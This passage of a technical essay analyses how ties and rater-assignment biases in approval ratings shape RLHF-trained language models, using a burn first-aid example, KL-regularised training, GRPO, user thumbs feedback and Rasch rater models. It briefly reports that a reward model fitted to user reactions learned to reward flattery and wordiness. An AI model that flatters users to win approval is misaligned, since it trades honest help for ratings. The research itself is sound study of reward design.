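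Zeckhauser also proves that if voting rules may use lotteries and the strength of voters' preferences matters, no voting system can guarantee an outcome that is both Pareto-optimal and non-dictatorial when people vote in their own interest. He concludes that economists should question whether Pareto optimality, a standard developed for competitive markets, is the right one for judging votes.

Brams and Sanver defend approval voting on different grounds. They argue that voters' judgements about which candidates are acceptable should take precedence over the usual criteria based on rankings. A ranking doesn't show whether a voter finds only the first choice acceptable or everyone except the last.

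One of Felsenthal's examples shows the disagreement. Of 100 voters, 51 rank the candidates a, b, c, 48 rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If each voter approves their top two, b wins with 100 approvals to a's 51. Felsenthal counts this as another cardinal sin because a majority ranks a first. On Brams and Sanver's view, b has a good claim to win because everyone finds b acceptable and almost half the voters reject a. A developer might reasonably prefer an answer that all the raters accept to one that 51% rank first and 49% reject.

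But this argument doesn't justify the tie between the burn answers. All three raters find both acceptable, so giving A the higher reward wouldn't override anyone's judgement. The same is true of any unanimous preference if the ballots are sincere. A developer could rank outputs by approvals and then use unanimous preferences to break ties, without placing a less approved output above a more approved one.

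Saari and Van Newenhizen object that relying on acceptability makes results depend too much on where voters set the threshold for an acceptable candidate. In their example, six of 15 voters rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. Each voter approves either their first choice or their top two. A always gets six approvals, but B can get anywhere from five to nine, and C from four to 15.

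| Added approvals | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 for B | 6 | 9 | 4 | B, A, C |
| 4 for B, 4 for C | 6 | 9 | 8 | B, C, A |
| 11 for C | 6 | 5 | 15 | C, A, B |
| 4 for B, 11 for C | 6 | 9 | 15 | C, B, A |

Every ballot is sincere, and nobody's ranking changes. Saari and Van Newenhizen say that any outcome is possible, which is slightly too strong for 15 voters. The order A, C, B can't occur because C's total would have to be a whole number between B's minimum of five and A's six. With twice as many voters in the same proportions, all six orders can occur. Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that such examples exist for any number of candidates above two, and for any system that lets voters choose among different ways of scoring their rankings.

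Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) reply in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that this flexibility is a virtue, because voters' choice of ballot can reflect how strongly they feel about the candidates. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) answer in *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* that the problem affects most sets of rankings, and that small changes in voters' decisions can alter the result.

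For ratings, which side of the disagreement is right depends on what determines the approval bar. If raters approve answers that are safe to follow, the bar carries information that a ranking would miss. If the bar depends on a rater's mood or on a vague word in the guidelines, the order of the outputs may change for no good reason. The problem disappears for raters with two-level preferences, because their preferences already determine which outputs to approve.

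Unanimous preferences also limit how much the result can vary. In the 15-voter example, no two candidates are in the same order on every voter's list. If everyone preferred C to B, sincere ballots could never put B ahead of C, which would rule out three of the six possible orders.

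## What a tied approval count does to the trained model

Somebody has to break a tie between two candidates in an election, perhaps by tossing a coin, but a developer can leave two outputs tied and continue training with equal rewards. How often users then see each output depends largely on the reference model, the version that training starts from.

Assume again that every rater judges every output and that the approval share is the reward. Assume too that all ballots are sincere, so a dominated output can tie with one that dominates it but can't beat it. Suppose the reference model gives one of three answers to the burn question. Answer x is the earlier answer A, which includes the warning signs, and has probability 0.2. Answer y is the earlier answer B, which omits them, and has probability 0.6. Answer z recommends butter and has probability 0.2. Every rater prefers x to y and y to z,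 and approves x and y but not z, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

### How the reference model settles the tie

Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model looks for the policy π that maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π_ref).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all outputs o of π(o) log(π(o)/π_ref(o)). It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two become more different. The number β is the strength of optimisation, and a larger β gives the penalty less weight. Many papers instead use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.

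*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. It adds a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative with respect to π(o) to zero:

r(o) − (1/β)(log(π(o)/π_ref(o)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(o) = log π_ref(o) + β r(o) + a constant, and therefore

π(o) ∝ π_ref(o) × exp(β r(o)).

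Halpern and colleagues use this formula for rewards fitted to comparisons. The derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so the formula also holds for approval shares. With β = 2, we multiply each approved answer's probability by e², or about 7.39, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
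| x | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| y | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.73 |
| z | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Training has almost eliminated the butter, but it moved most of the probability it took from z to y. The model now gives y more often, although every rater prefers x to y.

Stronger optimisation doesn't help. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the strength of the penalty. Here y stays three times as likely as x. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β grows, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to approved outputs. In the burn case, the probabilities approach 0.25 for x and 0.75 for y. A second round of training, with the trained policy as the new reference model,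 would leave the ratio unchanged.

The result changes if a single rater has a higher approval bar and rejects y. Answer y then has a reward of 2/3, and with β = 2 the probabilities are 0.37 for x and 0.58 for y. With β = 10 they are 0.90 and 0.10. Answer x overtakes y once β times the difference in reward exceeds log 3, where 3 is the ratio of y's probability to x's in the reference model. This never happens if the rewards are tied, but with a difference of 1/3 it happens at a β of about 3.3.

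GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation. One option had a reward of 1, and another, which the reference model favoured, had a reward of 0.75. With β defined as it is here, the formula predicted that the better option would take the lead at a β of about 7.6. In the simulation, it took the lead between 6.7 and 10.

### How this differs from a tie-break in an election

A fair coin toss would settle a single contest, with x and y equally likely to win. Under the reference model, x has one chance in four against y each time a user asks the question. Out of a thousand users with burns, about 725 would get y and 242 would get x.

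A coin also doesn't favour one kind of candidate, but a reference model may well do so, because its probabilities reflect the text it learned from. If short answers were common in that text, y starts ahead of x, and short answers about cuts and sprains probably start ahead of longer ones too. Ties on many prompts could then all go to the shorter answer.

To keep a model's outputs varied, GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. In the burn case with β = 2, the bonus for x would be (log 3)/2, or about 0.55, and x and y would each end with a probability of 0.49. This removes the reference model's bias toward y, but it can't make x more likely than y, because the approvals contain no evidence that x is the better answer.

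### When training doesn't reach the ideal policy

The 3:1 ratio assumes that training includes the penalty and finds the best policy. Some developers leave the penalty out, and then, as Dymetman notes, every policy that produces only approved outputs earns the maximum reward. A model that always gives x earns the same reward as one that always gives y, or one that mixes them in any proportion.

Which of these policies a model moves towards depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner that keeps a separate adjustable score for each output and turns the scores into probabilities. Under plain gradient ascent, each score changes at the rate

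probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

In the burn case the average reward starts at 0.8, so the rewards for x and y each exceed it by 0.2. The score for y rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while the score for x rises at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The score for y rises faster because the model already gives that answer more often.

If we follow these equations numerically until butter is down to 3%, y has a probability of about 0.83 and x about 0.13. The answer that all the raters like best is now rarer than before training. Sinha and colleagues argue that such a learner must eventually settle on one output. The drift is slow for tied outputs, because x and y barely exceed the average reward once butter becomes rare. A real language model also shares its parameters among all its outputs, so an update that favours y may also raise or lower the probability of x.

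Even with the penalty, a model may be unable to represent the ideal mixture. Dymetman trained a tiny model to produce sequences of three symbols, with a reward of 1 if the first and last symbols matched, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it couldn't reproduce the reference model's mixture of those nine. At β = 5, three sequences had 97% of the probability, and at β = 10 a single sequence had 97%. Six of the others, which would total about 49% in the ideal mixture, had almost disappeared. A model that collapsed this way on the burn question might always give x, but only by luck.

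### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the developer picks at random when several answers share the top reward. The probability of ending up with x is then

0.25 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ),

because at least one of the n answers has to be something other than butter, and a randomly chosen approved answer is x a quarter of the time. With eight answers the probability is almost exactly 25%.

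If the reward ranked x above y, the developer would get x whenever it appeared at least once. With n answers, the probability of that is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 83% for eight answers and 97% for sixteen. Writing more answers is therefore worthwhile if the reward distinguishes x from y. Otherwise, the extra answers only help avoid butter, and two or three are enough for that.

The method of breaking ties matters too. A developer who kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability would choose y whenever it appeared, which is more than 99.9% of the time with eight answers. A developer who compared the approved answers with each other would choose x instead.

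### Training on groups of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used training method that also samples several answers to the same prompt. It rates each answer relative to the others in its group. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, give the formula for this relative rating, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant).

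Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of five contains one x, three copies of y and one z. Answer x and each copy of y have a reward of 1, and z has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so x and each copy of y have an advantage of +0.5, and z has an advantage of −2.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows why no amount of sampling will separate x and y. With yes-or-no rewards, the update from a group depends on the contrast between its approved and rejected answers, scaled by how evenly the group is split. Since x and y are both approved, the update does not contrast them with each other.

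If all five answers are x or y, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group affects the policy only through the penalty. In the burn case, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's 3:1 ratio, so it would undo any chance shift towards x.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes groups with tied rewards in safety training. A harmful request can produce eight clean refusals, and a harmless one eight equally helpful answers, all with a reward of 1. The model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts, but began to learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. Tied groups are a plausible explanation, since a larger set is more likely to include prompts with mixed results, but the researchers did not report how many groups were tied.

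### Why ties become more common as models improve

If raters keep the same approval standards while the model improves, more of its answers meet every rater's standard. In the burn case, training raises the probability that an answer is approved from 0.80 to 0.97, so the chance that all eight answers in a group are approved rises from 17% to 77%.

More generally, if each of a model's answers to a prompt earns approval with probability p, then all the rewards in a group of G answers are equal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The developer can keep sampling until there is at least one approval and one rejection, but this can take many answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average number needed as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

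| Answers approved | Groups of eight with equal rewards | Average number of answers needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 17% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 95% | 66% | 20 |
| 99% | 92% | 100 |

These figures assume one yes-or-no verdict per answer. With several raters, if p is the share of answers that every rater approves, p^G is still the share of groups in which every rater approves every answer.

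Equal rewards are common in real training runs. Yu and colleagues examined a run on maths problems with eight answers per group and a reward for correctness. In 58.8% of its 16,882 steps, all the answers had the same reward. The figure rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. The figure includes groups in which every answer was wrong, which can be the larger problem for a weak model. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no training signal at the worst point of its training, when nearly all the answers were wrong.

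*DAPO* (2025) reports the trend only for correct answers. The number of prompts that the model answered correctly every time kept rising during training. To remedy this, the paper samples extra prompts and discards those with all-correct or all-wrong groups, which reached the same performance in fewer training steps. For the burn question, however, only groups that contain butter pass this filter. Training on these groups teaches the model to avoid butter, but x and y remain tied in all of them.

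A model judge can give most outputs the top score even when its scale has many levels. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a model judge scored plans for writing computer programs on a scale from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed, and gave 573 of 600 logged plans (95.5%) a 10. A policy trained with these scores solved 51.5% of the coding problems in the tests, compared with 54.9% for a policy trained with a reward model that had learned to tell good plans from slightly damaged ones. Mistakes in the judge's scores may explain some of this gap, but a judge that gives nearly every plan the top score can do little to distinguish good plans from better ones.

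*QUEST* (2026), a system that writes research reports, had a similar problem with a checklist. A judge marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, yet about half the total scores were close to the maximum. The judge then compared each report with one from a stronger model. QUEST's own model lost nearly every time, so almost all the rewards were zero. Comparisons can therefore also produce ties if the opponent is badly chosen.

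### When the lost distinction matters

With two-level preferences, a tie between approved outputs loses nothing, and keeping the reference model's mixture of them preserves some variety. Dymetman treats that mixture as the ideal result for this reason. This makes sense when "approved" means "correct", but not for the burn answers.

Suppose the raters would score x at 9 out of 10, y at 7 and z at 2. The reference model's answers then average 6.4. Training with β = 2 raises the average to 7.3, and stronger optimisation can raise it to 7.5 at most. A model that always gave x would average 9, so the tie lowers the average by at least 1.5 points. That is the two-point difference between x and y multiplied by 75%, the share of approved answers that are y.

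The tie lowers the trained model's average score only slightly if either of these numbers is small. If the raters scored y at 8.9, the tie would lower the average by less than 0.1 points under strong optimisation. If the reference model gave x with probability 0.6 and y with 0.2, the tie would lower it by 0.5 points, because three quarters of the reference model's approved answers would be x. Ties lower the average most when raters are lenient and the reference model usually produces the weaker of the answers they approve.

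These losses also matter more as training continues. At first, most of the possible improvement comes from eliminating bad answers, and approvals are good at that. In the burn example, moving from z to approved answers gains 1.1 points. After that, only choosing between x and y can raise the average, and approvals don't help with that choice.

A yes-or-no reward can also miss a decline in quality, because the approval share doesn't change if a model's approved answers slowly get worse but stay above every rater's bar. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied this with a model judge that applied seven criteria to maths and science answers. Cole modelled each verdict as an underlying score with a pass mark, then stretched the scores away from that mark by a factor of 1.5, which left every pass-or-fail verdict the same. When the judge could also give a middle grade, a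 statistical test on 1,024 answers detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. Cole constructed these changes artificially, and four searches of answers from ordinary training found no changes that the judge missed completely. The middle grade would help with the burn answers too, but only if the judge gave it to y, and the judges in the two studies of saturated scores might not have done so.

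Other parts of the reward can make the effect of a tie worse. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, which y earns by being shorter. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. With that weight, the formula multiplies y's odds against x by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and x practically disappears. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy, but it moves in the same direction.

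The same sensitivity can also favour x. If there were no bonus and one rater in a panel of 100 approved x but rejected y, x would have a reward of 1 and y a reward of 0.99. The formula would then make x about 7,300 times as likely as y, even though y is three times as likely as x under the reference model.

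## When different raters judge different outputs

In the examples so far, the same raters judged every output, much as voters in an election all judge the same candidates. In reward learning, each rater sees only a sample of the outputs, and Dai and Fleisig point out that nothing guarantees which raters judge which outputs. They also treat the raters as a sample from a larger population, so a preference is unanimous only if everyone in that population shares it.

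Sincere ballots are guaranteed to rule out reversals only when the same person judges both outputs. If two raters both prefer x to y, a strict rater who judges only x can reject it while a lenient rater who judges only y approves it. Then y gets the higher score even though both ballots are sincere.

### How often chance reverses a unanimous preference

Dai and Fleisig don't calculate how often this happens, but it is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose everyone in a large pool of raters prefers x, the burn answer with the warning signs, to y, the one without them. Suppose also that 40% approve neither answer, 20% approve only x and 40% approve both, so across the whole pool x has an approval share of 60% and y has 40%.

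The developer asks one randomly chosen rater about x and another about y. Answer y scores higher if the first rater rejects x and the second approves y, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Answer x scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and otherwise they tie.

For larger panels, we can add y's approvals to x's rejections. With n raters per output, each of the 2n judgements adds one to this total with probability 0.4, and y has more approvals than x exactly when the total exceeds n. With three raters per output, at least four of the six judgements must go against x. The probability is

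15 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 + 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.18.

| Raters per output | Separate panels: x ahead | Separate: tie | Separate: y ahead | Shared panel: x ahead | Shared: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% | 18% | 49% | 51% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 13% | 89% | 11% |
| 50 | 97% | 1% | 2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

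A shared panel never puts y ahead, but a small one often produces a tie. With three shared raters, the answers tie unless at least one rater belongs to the 20% who approve only x. Separate panels of three put x ahead slightly more often than a shared panel does, but they also put y ahead almost one time in five. Increasing each separate panel from one rater to three doesn't reduce these reversals, because the extra raters break ties in both directions.

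A reversal can do much more damage than a tie during training. Suppose x gets one approval out of three and y gets two. In the previous section's example, y started out three times as likely as x, and a tie would have kept that ratio. With β = 10, the difference of 1/3 in reward makes y about 84 times as likely as x. These errors average out if the developer consults new random raters each time the model produces either answer, but not if the developer keeps reusing one set of ratings.

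Larger panels reduce the error because the true gap stays at 20 percentage points while the random variation shrinks. With n raters per output, the standard deviation of the difference between the two measured approval shares is √(0.48/n), which is 40 points for three raters and about 7 for a hundred.

The gap exists only because some raters approve x and not y. If half the pool approved both answers and half approved neither, both would have a true share of 50%, and a shared panel would always tie them. Separate panels would put y ahead 25% of the time with one rater per output, 34% with three and 47% with a hundred. More raters make an exact tie less likely, so the chance that y comes out ahead approaches 50%. The margins shrink, but the previous section showed that even a difference of 0.01 can matter when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak.

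### A bias that more ratings don't remove

Chance reversals depend on raters being assigned at random, and real assignments may not be random. In the same pool, the lenient half of the raters approve both answers and the strict half approve neither. Suppose 80% of x's ratings come from the strict half and 80% of y's from the lenient half. As ratings accumulate, x's approval share approaches 20% and y's approaches 80%.

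Answer y then ranks above x 64% of the time with one rater per output, 90% with three and 99.7% with ten. Adding raters makes the wrong order more likely, even though every rater prefers x and applies the same bar to everything they judge.

Raters who approve only x make it harder for y to overtake x. In the long run, y overtakes x when the share of lenient raters on y's panel exceeds the combined share of lenient raters and x-only raters on x's panel. Lenient raters make up 40% of the 40–20–40 pool. If x goes to random raters from that pool, y overtakes it once lenient raters make up more than 60% of y's panel.

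A developer could cause this kind of bias with a sensible policy, such as sending long medical answers to nurses and short ones to general raters. If the nurses approve less readily, the longer answer to the burn question starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality.

### When users choose whether to press the button

Thumbs up and thumbs down from users have a similar problem, because users decide which outputs to rate. Suppose 1,000 people see answer x and 80% are satisfied with it, while 1,000 others see answer y and 70% are satisfied. Satisfied readers of x press thumbs up 2% of the time, and dissatisfied ones press thumbs down 10% of the time. For y, both rates are 5%. Answer x gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, or 44% approval, while y gets 35 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, or 70%.

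Nie and colleagues report comparable patterns in reactions to Meta's social chat characters. Users often left no thumbs up on an early clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed, so a model fitted to these reactions favoured wordy responses over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the fitted model learned to reward flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type of conversation instead of from the quality of the response.

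Filtering the data may not help much. When Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict heart reactions, it developed a bias against safe responses. They tried using a small safety classifier to remove the examples responsible, but saw only a marginal improvement and kept the examples in.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain why thumbs alone aren't enough to determine how many users are satisfied. Each topic has three unknowns: the share of good responses and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users react. The data supply only two numbers, the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. Suppose 1,000 responses receive 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Those counts fit a case where 40% of the responses were good and all users reacted 5% of the time. They also fit a case where 80% were good, satisfied users reacted 2.5%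 of the time and dissatisfied users reacted 15% of the time.

They tested possible corrections on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from 1 to 10, and they counted scores of 7 or more as good. They grouped the prompts by topic and simulated users, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones. Of the 10,232 responses they kept, 62.5% were good, but a simple average of the simulated feedback gave an estimate of 26%. Weighting each topic by how common it was still left an error of about 25 percentage points.

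The most accurate method added the rough assumptions that satisfied users react about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to react, with wide margins around both figures. Its estimate was 55%, which was off by 8 points, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic were equally likely to react, the simple average was off by only 2.5 points and the correction by 12.5. Morandi and Viswanathan set the 7% figure to suit their simulator, so a developer who knows less about its users could do worse.

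This method estimates the average quality of a topic. It doesn't determine which of two answers to the same prompt is better, since both belong to the same topic. To correct the order of x and y, a developer needs to know how raters' tendency to react differs between them.

#### Corrections for individual outputs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, attempt such a correction for actions like copying a response. They assume that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act. A response that nobody copies may be bad, or it may be enjoyable conversation that nobody needs to paste elsewhere. Their method jointly fits one model of whether users like a response and another of whether they act, and uses both to estimate how likely each uncopied response is to have been liked.

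They simulated missing reactions in three rated datasets and left the test ratings intact. On one dataset, a reward model that treated every uncopied response as bad explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, while their reward model explained 52%. They also trained policies against reward models fitted to a safety dataset. A seven-billion-parameter policy scored 0.93 on a test of resistance to harmful requests when trained with their reward model, and 0.84 with the simple one.

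Copying data can't confirm the assumptions behind the correction. If 80% of users like a response and 10% of those users copy it, it gets as many copies as a response that 40% like and 20% of those users copy. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it already has the correct probabilities for these cases. It also assumes that, for a given response, liking it and being inclined to act are independent. In the simulation, users were more inclined to act on responses they liked, so the good results don't test the conditions of the proof, though they do suggest that the method can tolerate some departure from them.

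A small set of trusted ratings supplies some of the missing information. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, consider yes-or-no ratings that are wrong at different rates for different outputs. If μ is the chance that a true approval appears as a rejection, and ν is the chance of the opposite error, then

observed approval = (1 − μ − ν) × true approval + ν.

Suppose x has a true approval share of 80%, but 30% of its approvals are recorded as rejections, while y has a true share of 70% and loses only 5% of its approvals. If there are no errors in the other direction, the observed shares are 56% for x and 66.5% for y. Dividing these by 0.7 and 0.95 restores the right order, but this requires knowing the error rates. Pan and colleagues estimate them by matching the corrected ratings to trusted ratings of similar outputs. Developers can get trusted ratings from expert audits or by asking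 several people about the same output.

This method assumes that each output has one correct label, which fits mistaken clicks better than differences in standards. If strict raters reject x and lenient raters approve it, neither group has made an error, but the people who supply the trusted ratings set the standard for everyone.

Another approach is to learn from users who never rate responses. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers and used webcams to track where they looked. The workers asked language models 1,336 questions and had to rate the responses before moving on, so they couldn't choose which ones to judge.

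In the tasks that showed two responses side by side, reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time. Adding behavioural data raised this to 64%. Mouse movements helped more than eye tracking overall, partly because people have to scroll through long responses. Using behavioural data could reduce the bias from who presses a button, but the models were still wrong 36% of the time, and people would have to accept much closer monitoring. It could also introduce a new bias if mouse movements reveal less about short responses than long ones.

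### Giving the same raters both outputs

The most direct way to prevent reversals is to have the same raters judge both x and y. If each rater applies the same threshold to both, y can't get more approvals than x. This need not require more ratings, since three people judging both answers give six judgements, as many as two panels of three judging one answer each. The raters can also differ between prompts. Training methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer could give each prompt its own panel and have that panel judge the whole group of answers.

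Partial overlap between the panels only partly solves the problem. In the 40–20–40 pool with three raters per output, y comes out ahead 18% of the time if the panels share no raters, 15% if they share one, 10% if they share two, and never if they share all three.

Overlap also shows whether a preference could be unanimous. Suppose separate panels show that 60% of raters approve x and 40% approve y. Everyone might prefer x, or 60% might approve only x and 40% only y. If each rater judges both answers, the second case can be identified because some raters approve y and reject x. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result for comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can look the same as one divided between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can distinguish them under certain assumptions.

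Shared panels have drawbacks. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, explains that testing the same people under several conditions removes the variation between people, but that practice and carry-over between conditions can affect the results. A rater who has just read the warning signs in x may judge y more harshly, which would help here, but a rater who reads y first may become stricter before reaching x. Varying the order between raters stops this from consistently favouring one answer, though individual ballots can still have gaps.

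People also can't judge every answer a model produces during training, but a panel of model judges can. This makes complete overlap much more practical with model judges, although it doesn't correct mistakes they all share.

Developers may be able to have several raters judge the same outputs only for testing. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of responses in a set, then trained reward models on different selections of the labels. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, a model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was 71.0% accurate, and a model trained only on unanimous pairs was 70.9% accurate. But when the researchers tested on single random labels, the trained models looked barely better than an untrained one. The annotators compared two responses directly, so differences in how readily they approve of a response couldn't distort the results, as they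 can when raters approve or reject each response separately.

### Random assignment

If the same raters can't judge both answers, the developer can assign raters at random. This removes the bias that would come from sending x to strict raters and y to lenient ones. The whole population approves x at least as often as y, and random panels estimate those approval rates without favouring either answer.

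Random assignment requires more ratings. In the 40–20–40 pool, reducing the chance of a reversal to 1% takes about 60 raters per output. If only 5% of raters approved x and rejected y, it would take more than a thousand, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap in approval rates. Random assignment also prevents the developer from sending medical answers only to people with medical training. One compromise is to choose qualified raters first, then assign the answers among them at random.

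Users pose a harder problem because, even if a developer asks a random sample of them for a rating, many will ignore the request, and those who respond may differ from the rest. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that asking for feedback too often can make users less satisfied.

Even perfect random assignment fails if the output itself changes the rater's standard. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group rated 221. The average ratings were 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, though surely nobody in either group thought 9 was larger. Birnbaum attributed this to people comparing each number with others that have the same number of digits. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, reject this explanation and attribute the result to the 1–10 scale and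 the instructions. On their account, a developer's rating scale and the wording of the guidelines are part of the problem, and adding raters wouldn't have corrected the order.

### Fitting a bar for each rater

A third remedy is to estimate how strict each rater is and allow for it. The many-facet Rasch model, which is widely used for assessments that depend on human raters, does this by placing raters and outputs on one scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to judgements about hate speech, where a more severe rater needs stronger evidence before marking a comment as hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and model raters of summaries. In its version, the odds of the next higher rating depend on the quality of the summary minus the severity of the rater, with further adjustments for the criterion and the rating level. With one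 criterion and only two ratings, this reduces to

probability of approval = σ(quality of the output − severity of the rater),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Severity acts as the rater's approval bar, except that an output near the bar has a chance of going either way.

Suppose strict raters approve x 27% of the time and lenient raters approve y 73% of the time. The log-odds are −1 and 1. We can't yet tell which answer is better, because raising x's quality and the strict raters' severity by the same amount wouldn't change any prediction. Now suppose both groups judge a third answer, w, which the strict raters approve 18% of the time and the lenient raters 82%. Their log-odds are −1.5 and 1.5, so the strict raters' severity is 3 points higher. On the lenient raters' scale, x therefore scores −1 + 3 = 2, compared with 1 for y, so x is the better answer.

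The method therefore still needs some overlap, but the two groups can share answers other than x and y. When every rater judges every output, the fitted bars don't change the order at all. The best fit sets each output's expected number of approvals, summed over the raters, equal to its actual number:

Σᵣ σ(quality − severityᵣ) = number of approvals.

The left side increases with quality, so outputs with more approvals get higher scores and outputs with equal numbers of approvals tie. In effect, the model extends approval voting to incomplete panels. It can't recover a preference that the approvals don't reflect. If half the raters always approve both burn answers and half always reject both, it can at best correct a false lead for y to a tie.

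Accurate estimates also require many judgements from each rater. Employees or model judges may be able to provide enough, but someone who leaves a heart on one message in a thousand won't. The usual models also assume that each rater's severity is constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity may depend on what the rater is judging and may change during a session, partly in response to earlier items. If the nurses are strict about medical answers but lenient about recipes, a bar estimated from both will be too low for the burn answers, and x will still score lower than it should.

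## Fitting one reward model to the ratings

Most of the scores so far have come directly from an output's own ratings. A fitted reward model also has to score unrated outputs, based on the ratings of other outputs. This step can reverse a unanimous preference even when the same raters judge every rated output and make no mistakes.

### When each output has its own score

Suppose first that the reward model can give each rated output any score, whatever scores the others have. A model of approvals sets the probability of a thumbs up at σ(u), so the best fit makes σ(u) equal to the approval share:

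u = log(approval share / (1 − approval share)).

This score rises with the approval share, so it ranks outputs in the same order as their approval counts. If one panel casts sincere ballots on every output, an output can tie with one that every rater likes less, but it can't score below it. An output that everyone approves would get an infinite score, so in practice developers limit how large scores can get.

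Separate scores also preserve unanimous preferences when the data are comparisons. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove this in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. Suppose a beats b more often than b beats a and, for every third option x, a beats x more often than b does and loses to x less often. Then the best-fitting score for a is at least as high as the score for b.

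Suppose the best fit gave b the higher score. Swapping the two scores would raise the probability the model assigns to a's wins over b, which are the more common result. It would also raise the probabilities of a's wins over each x and lower those of b's wins over x, which again matches the data better. The swapped scores would then fit better than the best fit, which is a contradiction.

The condition on third options matters when some pairs are compared more often than others. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. If a rule never scored an option below one it had always beaten, it would have to tie all three, despite a's 100 wins over b. Halpern and colleagues show that when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of the Borda count, a voting rule that respects unanimous preferences.

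A reward model that fits a separate score to each output can't score a new one. To score new outputs, it has to use features that outputs share, so the ratings of one output affect the scores of others.

### A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest model of this kind. As in Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, each output is a list of features, and each rater ranks outputs by a weighted sum. The reward of an output c is a weighted sum too,

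r(c) = ⟨θ, c⟩.

The developer sees every rater's full ranking and chooses the single θ that minimises a total loss. For each rater who prefers a to b, the loss includes a term ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), which is large when r(b) is much larger than r(a). The Bradley–Terry model corresponds to ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ).

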